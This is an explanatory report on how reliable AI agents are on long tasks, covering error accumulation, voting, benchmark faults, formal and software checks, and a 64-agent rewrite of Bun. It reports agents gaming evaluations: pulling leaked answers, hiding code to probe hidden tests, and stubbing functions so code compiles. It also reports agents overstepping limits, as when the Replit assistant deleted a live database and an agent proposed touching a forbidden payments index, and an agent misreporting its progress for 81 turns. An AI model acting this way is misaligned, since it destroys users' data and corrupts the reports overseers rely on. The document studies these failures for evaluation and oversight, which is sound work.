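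Across nine models and four kinds of task, pⁿ, which assumes the same accuracy p at each of n steps, fit the results better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 cases. The fit is only approximate, because accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly current agents' performance would collapse.

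Mittal also shortened the history that the model could see, a common way to save money, and success fell faster. Sinha and colleagues, however, had found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning. The results may differ because a record of past mistakes can mislead a model, while a record of its own reasoning can help it continue.

In a third study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and made tasks longer by adding subtasks. Success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, rather than falling steadily or following a simple pⁿ curve. The drop came after very few added subtasks in web browsing and much later in database work. Some failures became more common only in long tasks. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the part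 of a database that holds payments, and much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index from it, even though the instruction is still in the text the model receives.

### How an early mistake survives

Agents often have the information they need to recover from a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent a question addressed to Alex to somebody else. For 81 turns it reported that it was still expecting a reply.

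The researchers traced where the error began in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool noticed a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

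These percentages do not measure how often agents recover, because the study includes only failures. A Claude model also did the detailed reading, although its findings about where errors began were broadly compatible with human labels. Still, the results suggest that reviewers might best spend their time checking the plan and the first few actions. They could then catch many errors before the agent builds on them, rather than when inspecting the finished work.

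### Why the studies can disagree

Hamilton's curve compares different tasks, whereas Mittal and Sinha and colleagues follow what happens inside a task. The two can give opposite answers even if both are right. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The hazard rate never changes within any task. But the hard tasks soon fail, so the longer the tasks, the more of the successes come from easy ones:

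| Length of task | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent chance of failure in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

Someone who saw only the combined results could wrongly conclude that agents become safer as they work. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that it applies to the curves in this debate, since a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

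Running the same task more than once can help distinguish these possibilities. If the hazard rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the rate falls during a task, the two runs are harder, because the agent goes through the risky first minutes twice, and if the rate rises, they are easier.

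Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard rate. The rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in METR's older results. In the newer results, it appeared to rise for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

This evidence is tentative. The test assumes that separate runs do not share causes of failure and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be confirmed from the data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. An apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for models faster than they get longer for people. To find out, researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths, many times each.

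*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks. For now, pⁿ is a useful first estimate for work made up of similar steps but a poor one for other work.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long tasks concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple study that Marcus saw as support for his view. The researchers made the Tower of Hanoi puzzle longer by adding discs. Beyond a certain number, the models stopped solving it altogether, even when given the method. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

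Sinha and colleagues disagree. They point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so the models had the right plan but made errors in carrying it out. This is plausible because a tower of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 8 discs 77% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time and 12 discs only 2% of the time. On a chart, this would look like a sudden collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move had not changed.

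Alex Lawsen criticized the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He noted that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers exceeded the models' output limit. He also suggested asking for a program that prints the moves, which requires understanding the method but not writing out every move. Many agents can run programs, so they could avoid most of the risk of accumulating errors this way, but not in steps that require judgment, such as reading a thousand complaints.

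The dispute matters for oversight because the remedy depends on why the model fails. Repeating the attempt can help a great deal if the model can work out what to do but occasionally makes a mistake in doing it, but not if it cannot work out what to do.

### Voting on every step

Suppose the software asks a model for each step three times, independently, and takes the majority answer. With an error rate of 1%, a wrong answer can win only if at least two of the three runs are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 74%. More runs help further:

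| Runs per step | Error rate per step | 1,000 steps completed | 1,000,000 steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | Practically never |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

The cost of running the model grows only in proportion to the number of runs, while every two added runs cut the error rate by a factor of about 30. So even if errors accumulate exponentially within a single run, as LeCun assumes, a system may still be able to complete very long tasks.

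*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. For each move, a fresh copy of the model received only the current position, the previous move and the method. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which the researchers regarded as signs of confusion.

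Giving each copy only the information for one move also protected it from self-conditioning, because its input contained no history of mistakes. But the researchers had divided the work into tiny steps and supplied the method, and an ordinary program could have solved the puzzle instantly. They showed that a system can be far more reliable than the model inside it, but not that the system can work out how to divide up an unfamiliar task.

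Voting also depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose the model still makes mistakes on 1% of steps, but a tenth of these are misunderstandings it repeats in every run. Three runs per step then complete 1,000 steps only about 29% of the time, instead of 74%. Adding more runs can't raise this above 37%, because voting doesn't remove the shared errors. Copies of one model have the same training and often the same weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting made their models only slightly better at long additions, and Kalai and colleagues' consistency check on factual questions also missed errors that a model made twice. Using different models, or wording the request differently each time, may reduce the number of shared errors.

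This problem can be avoided when steps are easy to check. A program can compare a proposed move with the rules of the puzzle and reject an illegal one, even if every copy of the model suggested it. Checks also limit how far an error can spread. Without them, an agent with a half-life of 16 hours fails a 16-hour job half the time. If the job divides into one-hour pieces, the agent completes each piece about 96% of the time. With a reliable check after each piece, the agent can repeat any that fail, and on average it will have to repeat fewer than one of the 16.

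Much important work lacks such steps. Two good replies to an upset customer may have no sentence in common, so software cannot pick the most common answer, and there is no fixed rule for deciding which is better. Some actions can also be tried only once. An agent can compare three drafts of an email, but it cannot send all three and then keep only the best.

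## Whether more capable models are more reliable

Voting and checks cannot correct the errors in every task, so it matters how dependable a single run of a model is. Newer models solve many more tasks than older ones, but they are not necessarily more dependable.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. In a summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they conclude that the models became far more capable over two years but "only slightly more reliable". In their detailed results, though, some parts of reliability improved a great deal and others hardly at all.

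### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps, and each has one correct answer. The second comes from the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. The group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

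To measure consistency, the researchers planned five identical runs of each task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's outcome score is:

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 when p is 1, 0.64 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0.5, so a single failure in ten runs lowers the score by more than a third. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the formula measures how consistent the results are, regardless of whether the agent succeeds. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, solved 20.5% of the airline tasks but had an outcome score of 0.76. The researchers also compared which actions the agent took, in what order, and how much each run cost.

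To measure robustness, the researchers divided the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so a question might become "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In another, they renamed data fields and changed date formats. In a third, they made some of the agent's tools fail.

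The predictability measures use each agent's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100, after it finished a task. These measures are calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task.

To measure safety, the researchers used GPT-4o to search the records of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a failure to check a customer's identity. They calculated overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and left safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

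### What improved and what did not

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows how uneven progress has been. The table compares its τ-bench results with those of GPT-5.2, released four months earlier, and includes GPT-5.5's results on GAIA. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures come from four pages of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*: *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for GAIA, *Benchmark* and *Agent*.

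| | GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Calibration clearly improved from one generation of models to the next. Older models often had high confidence on tasks they failed. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had a calibration score of 0.33 on τ-bench. The confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's, is much closer to their actual success rates.

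Compliance also improved over the two years. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The violations GPT-5.5 did commit had an average severity of 0.6, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

Consistency of outcome barely improved. With five runs per task, GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 on GAIA means that two runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can tackle a task in more ways. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Their costs also varied widely, particularly on GAIA.

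Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. One agent answered only 25.7% of GAIA questions correctly but had an overall reliability of 0.82, higher than GPT-5.5's, because it failed consistently and was fairly good at recognising its failures.

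Agents were also more sensitive to wording on GAIA. In an airline task, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions, but in an open-ended search, a slightly different reading can send the agent to different websites, and the misunderstanding then grows. An organisation that tests an agent only on tightly structured tasks could therefore overestimate how well the agent will handle open-ended ones.

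Discrimination also differed by task. On GAIA, the 15 agents scored between 0.57 and 0.80, and the most accurate agent had the lowest score. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues say that discrimination has generally improved in recent models. But their charts show that for most models, setting aside the cases they were least confident about helped no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better.

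Claude Opus 4.7 was also the only model that consistently underestimated its own performance on GAIA. It is cautious in other tests as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it declines more questions than the previous version, which reduced its hallucination rate from 61% to 36% with little change in accuracy. A developer can evidently make a model more dependable in one respect without making it much more accurate.

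### How firm the results are

The researchers corrected their formula for consistency after four readers noticed a mistake. The original formula gave a task a score of zero unless every run ended the same way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five and 0.04 for three. In *New Paper*, an essay about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for consistency. Under the old formula, those figures are the share of tasks on which all of an agent's runs agreed. They are still informative, but they are not comparable with the newer scores.

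The agents could also cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a folder the agents could open, and some file paths contained the name of the test. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the file, hid the test's name and blocked common sites. They also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. These problems could distort consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will succeed every time and one that cannot open a file will fail every time. After making these fixes and including newer models, the researchers found the same general trend.

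The airline results come from only 26 tasks. The paper describes five runs of each, or 130 in total, but the published percentages fit 78 runs, or three of each task, rather than 130. If there were 78 runs, GPT-5.2 had the same outcome every time on 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21, so a single task accounts for the whole difference in consistency between them. The drop in compliance from 0.95 to 0.94 comes from one extra run with a violation. GPT-5.5's discrimination score is a rough estimate because it depends on just 16 failed runs.

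The overall score may also hide progress. A third of it is robustness, which was already close to its maximum for most models and could hardly rise. Robustness scores were high partly because the test with failing tools was mild. The researchers' software interrupted 20% of calls but retried each interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. On those figures, only about 2% of calls left the agent to handle a failure itself. The researchers acknowledge that their changes to tools and data cover only a small part of what can go wrong in practice.

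Each set of tasks used only one agent design, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools and decides when to call the model. The design can matter a great deal. In Princeton University's *HAL*, the same group reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another test, CORE-Bench, when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the group's own design. That result concerns accuracy, but a better design might also make an agent more consistent, for example by having it follow a fixed sequence of steps.

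Other choices may have made the agents look more reliable than they are. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and an organisation that uses a higher setting to get better answers may see more variation. They also used GPT-4o, by now an old model, to judge whether an agent had broken the rules. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the study covers models available up to May 2026 rather than the newest ones.

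### Whether accuracy makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would need no separate attention if models were always right, because they would then also be perfectly consistent. But they say that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Until models reach it, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as the steady and erratic agents. The researchers also expect the gap to persist because tests will become harder as models improve.

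The sceptic has a stronger case when agents are very accurate. Under their formula, an agent with overall accuracy A cannot have an average consistency score below (2A − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so consistency can still vary a great deal between agents. At 99% it is 0.96, which leaves little variation to measure. An organisation therefore learns a lot from measuring the reliability of an agent that succeeds four times in five, and less from measuring that of one that almost never fails, although it would still matter how much harm the remaining failures do.

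The argument about harder tests is weaker, because a fixed job, such as handling a company's refund requests, does not get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. A model's accuracy on that job may eventually rise so high that variation between runs no longer matters, even while the same model remains erratic on the hardest research tasks.

In the Princeton results, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable, but the gain is small. Across the 15 agents on GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.76, and the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. However, an agent that is ten percentage points more accurate scores only about 0.02 higher on overall reliability, on average.

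A 2024 Nature article by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues made a stronger claim in its title, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The models available then are long out of date. The Princeton results don't show such a decline in newer agents, except on particular measures such as discrimination on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse.

Evidence from other groups is less direct. Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests of GPT-4o also found a large gap between solving a task once and solving it every time, but they do not show whether that gap has narrowed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found real progress in choosing a tool for a single request, short web tasks and narrow coding jobs. It also describes a test of ten leading agents in which extra attempts at a task did not reliably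 help, because the agents could not identify which attempts had worked. That supports the Princeton group's concern about discrimination, since an agent that cannot identify its successful attempts is poorly equipped to choose which results to send to a person.

### Letting confidence decide what people see

An organisation that cannot review everything could have people check only the cases in which the model is least confident. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence contain 300 of the errors. Even a reviewer who corrects all 300 only lowers the overall error rate from 5% to 2%, because the other 200 errors are among the 9,000 cases that nobody checks.

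Better discrimination would put more of the errors in the flagged group. The table gives rough estimates for when a person always reviews the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence and does so without mistakes. It assumes that the model's confidence follows two equally wide bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers.

| Discrimination | Errors found in the 1,000 flagged cases | Errors left in the other 9,000 | Error rate in unseen cases |
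|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 50 | 450 | 5.0% |
| 0.57 (lowest on GAIA) | 75 | 425 | 4.7% |
| 0.76 (GPT-5.5 on GAIA) | 180 | 320 | 3.6% |
| 0.80 (highest on GAIA) | 210 | 290 | 3.2% |
| 0.89 | 300 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 0.98 | 450 | 50 | 0.6% |

None of the 15 agents distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones on GAIA well enough to find 300 of the errors under these assumptions. The comparison is rough, because the agents failed far more than 5% of GAIA questions and might detect their errors better or worse on easier tasks.

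The organisation could instead review more cases, but the work grows quickly. At a discrimination score of 0.76, a person would have to read about 6,250 of the 10,000 cases to find 450 of the 500 errors. At a score of 0.89, they would have to read about 3,650.

Calibration alone does not show which cases to review. A model that reports 95% confidence on all 10,000 cases and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated but, like the erratic agent, gives no reason to review one case before another. If the organisation reviews a fixed number of cases, overconfidence does not affect which ones the model flags, as long as their ranking by confidence stays the same. With a fixed threshold, such as reviewing everything below 90%, an overconfident model would let more errors through.

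Good calibration helps an organisation decide whether the unreviewed cases are safe enough. In the original example, a well-calibrated model's confidence would average 70% on the flagged cases and about 97.8% on the rest. The organisation could then estimate that about 200 errors remained among the 9,000 unreviewed cases, and either accept them or review more. It would need to check that estimate against a random sample of the unreviewed cases, since calibration measured on old work may not hold for new work.

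Self-rated confidence may not be the best signal of whether an agent's run succeeded. A second model could judge this from the record of the run, or developers could train a program to predict failures from the agent's actions. Rabanser and colleagues used self-ratings because customers of commercial models usually cannot see the network's internal workings, and the other methods require extra money, time or labelled examples. Their results therefore reflect what an ordinary customer can easily obtain.

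The Princeton agents rated their confidence only after they had finished, when a real customer might already have received the wrong refund. To use these ratings for advance approval, the software would have to hold back the final action until the agent had rated its confidence and, in doubtful cases, a person had reviewed the action. A rating afterwards is enough for work that people can reverse, such as sorting documents.

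## Whether software can check a model's work in place of a person

An organisation that cannot trust a model's confidence in its answers can use software to check them, so that nobody has to read every output. How far the software can replace a person depends on what passing the check shows. A proof checker can show that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, whereas a second model's approval does not prove that an answer is correct.

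### Formal proofs

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a precise formal language. It confirms that each step follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Unless Lean itself has a fault, it rejects any wrong step, however convincing the step looks to a reader and whether a mathematician or an LLM wrote it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, therefore treat formal proofs as a remedy for LLMs' unreliability in mathematics. A model's bad attempts, even a thousand of them, use up only computing time.

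In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. The company published a 249-page manuscript and Lean versions of all ten proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a step the author has not proved. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a model's attempts at ten other research problems. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

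Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author claims to have proved. If a statement accidentally covers only numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of it, because no such numbers exist. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* therefore lists the translation into formal language among the things experts still need to validate. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped formalise the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

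In October 2026, OpenAI published further manuscripts, and Lean proofs cover many but not all of the results. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician mainly has to check the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Somebody has to follow the whole argument for each of the other results.

Engineers can prove that some programs and chip designs meet a formal specification, but few jobs have a check this strong because most work has no such specification.

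### Compilers and tests

A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. In some languages, these rules exclude whole classes of faults. Rust, for example, normally rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, a common cause of crashes and security holes. But a compiler has no information about what the program is for, so it can accept a program that charges every customer twice.

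A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can detect the double charge if somebody thought to test for it. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected result on that input, so a calendar program could pass a thousand tests and still fail on 29 February.

Some office work has similar checks. Accounting software can confirm that debits equal credits, for instance, but the books would still balance if a payment were recorded under the wrong customer.

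### Faulty tests

Tests can themselves be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of programming ability, consists of 500 human-reviewed tasks from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model did not consistently solve. According to Useful Machines, OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, even if every unaudited task was sound.

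In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, mostly in one of four ways:

- The tests insist on details of the code that the description never mentions.
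- The description leaves out a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

Most of these faults cause correct work to fail, which makes models look worse than they are. Tests that check too little are more dangerous for an organisation that wants to stop reading a model's code, because they let mistakes through.

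The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests may have been too lax, and some models may have guessed the missing details or seen the solution before.

### Gamed scores

A model can also find the answer without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

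Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a measurement by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the fix from those records or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had therefore retrieved the fix in about 55% of all tasks. Because its score fell by only 14 percentage points without that access, it could probably have solved most of those tasks itself, but the original score did not show which ones.

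Cheating had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its preliminary submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

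| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An evaluator who overlooked the cheating would have reported a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the one METR's standard method gives. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

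Keeping tests where the agent cannot read or change them, as McCarthy's team did with many of its scenarios, makes cheating harder. But an organisation also needs to look at how the agent passed, at least for a sample of tasks, because a copied answer can get the same score as an original solution.

### Rules and permissions

Other software restricts an agent's actions. A payment system might reject any refund above $200, for example, and a database might let an agent read records but not delete them. These limits apply whatever text the model generates, as long as the agent cannot change them. An instruction in a prompt is weaker because the model may not follow it. The Replit coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, but it could not have done so if it had lacked permission to delete.

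Permissions limit the damage from a mistake but do not ensure the work is correct. The payment system would still allow a $150 refund to the wrong customer.

This kind of check suits work such as payments, bookings and changes to files, where every action passes through software that can recognise it. It helps little when the output is advice, because the harm depends on the content of the advice and whether someone follows it.

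### A second model as reviewer

When no program can decide whether an output is correct, an organisation can have another LLM check it for mistakes. Organisations often also give the reviewing LLM the request and any source documents. They can use this method on almost anything, including reports, medical summaries and letters to customers. However, the reviewing LLM can also misread a document, so its approval does not guarantee that the output is correct, and it can report faults that do not exist.

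OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives some idea of how model reviewers compare with experts. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated them by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken.

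For 74% of the tasks the agents flagged, the faults they identified overlapped with those the engineers identified. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the cases in which bad work could pass.

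The audit probably somewhat overstates how well the agents would perform alone. A researcher made the final decision on the agents' findings, and the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming their own first opinion, which may have increased agreement. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the audit cannot show how many faults every reviewer missed.

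### Why shared errors weaken a second opinion

A reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that did the work. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer misses every error that comes from a misunderstanding it shares with the model, and catches 90% of the rest. The table shows how many errors remain, assuming a second reviewer has the same misunderstandings but otherwise works independently.

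| Errors that the models share | Left after one reviewer | Left after two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 10 of 100 | 19 | 10.9 |
| 50 of 100 | 55 | 50.5 |

If the models share half of their errors, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. Majority voting has the same limit.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

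An organisation therefore gains less than it might expect by buying its reviewer from another supplier. But the 60% figure does not show how many errors such a reviewer would miss, because noticing a mistake can be easier than finding the right answer. To measure this, the organisation could insert known errors into a sample of work and count how many the reviewer catches.

### A model that reviews itself

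The cheapest way to check a model's work is to have the same model review it, but that model is also the reviewer most likely to repeat the original mistake. In 2023, Kambhampati and two colleagues tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, a puzzle that involves colouring a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. A short program can check any answer.

GPT-4 solved few of the puzzles, and it did even worse when it had to criticise and revise its own answers, partly because it rejected correct ones. It solved many more when a program checked its answers and sent back the wrong ones. Telling GPT-4 only that an answer was wrong worked about as well as listing the mistakes. Most of the improvement came because GPT-4 made several attempts, one happened to be right, and the program could identify it.

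GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models often check and revise their reasoning before they answer. Studies of these newer models are more encouraging, but the results depend on what the model has to judge. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, which compares two of a model's answers, removed many false answers. The confidence ratings in Rabanser and colleagues' study were less useful for identifying wrong results.

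This difference makes sense because a model can detect that two dates don't match without information about which is correct, but to rate a single date it needs some information about whether that date is right.

### How 64 agents translated Bun

Bun, a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript and TypeScript, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time moved 535,496 lines of code in 11 days while he supervised. Sumner says running the model cost about $165,000, and thinks the same work would have taken three engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a commercial reason to present the project favourably.

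The job was unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what counted as correct. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On one type of computer, there were more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Rust's compiler could also reject many of the memory faults that had led Sumner to change languages. A team that builds a new product has no old version to compare it with and usually has far fewer tests.

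Sumner also added model reviewers. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, also running Claude, looked for reasons it would fail. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to accept an argument that had misled the writer. They caught faults that the compiler had not detected. In one, the program left another piece of software to close a connection later, but immediately released the memory needed to close it.

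The agents also found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced faulty functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing useful. He fixed this by changing the instructions, for example by telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Agents also disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes, until he banned those commands. He had to enforce limits on memory and processor use for some demanding tests, and the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

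The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. He had also read much of the new code alongside the original and checked that the reviewers were finding discrepancies. So a person watched and corrected the process throughout, although nobody read every line.

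### What the checks on Bun missed

By July, the team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and Sumner says it has fixed them all. That is about one fault for every 28,000 lines of the original, counting only those people had noticed. All 19 had got past the compiler, the tests and the reviewers.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. For example, programmers can write a line that checks whether an assumption holds. Zig runs everything in that line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents used leaves the line out of the version that users receive. One such line also contained a step that Bun needed, so the program worked for developers but failed for some users.

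Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent never replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted, but that does not rule out changes to what a test accepts.

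Others doubted how much protection the compiler gave. Rust lets programmers turn off some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe", and about 4% of the new code is in such blocks. A mistake in an unsafe block can cause memory faults elsewhere. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a bug report about a function that could leave the program pointing to memory it had already released, even when called from code not marked unsafe. Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of unsafe blocks undermines the main reason for the translation.

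Tests by Prisma, an outside company, suggest that the new version fixed some memory problems. Prisma ran the same script on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing, while the new version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds.

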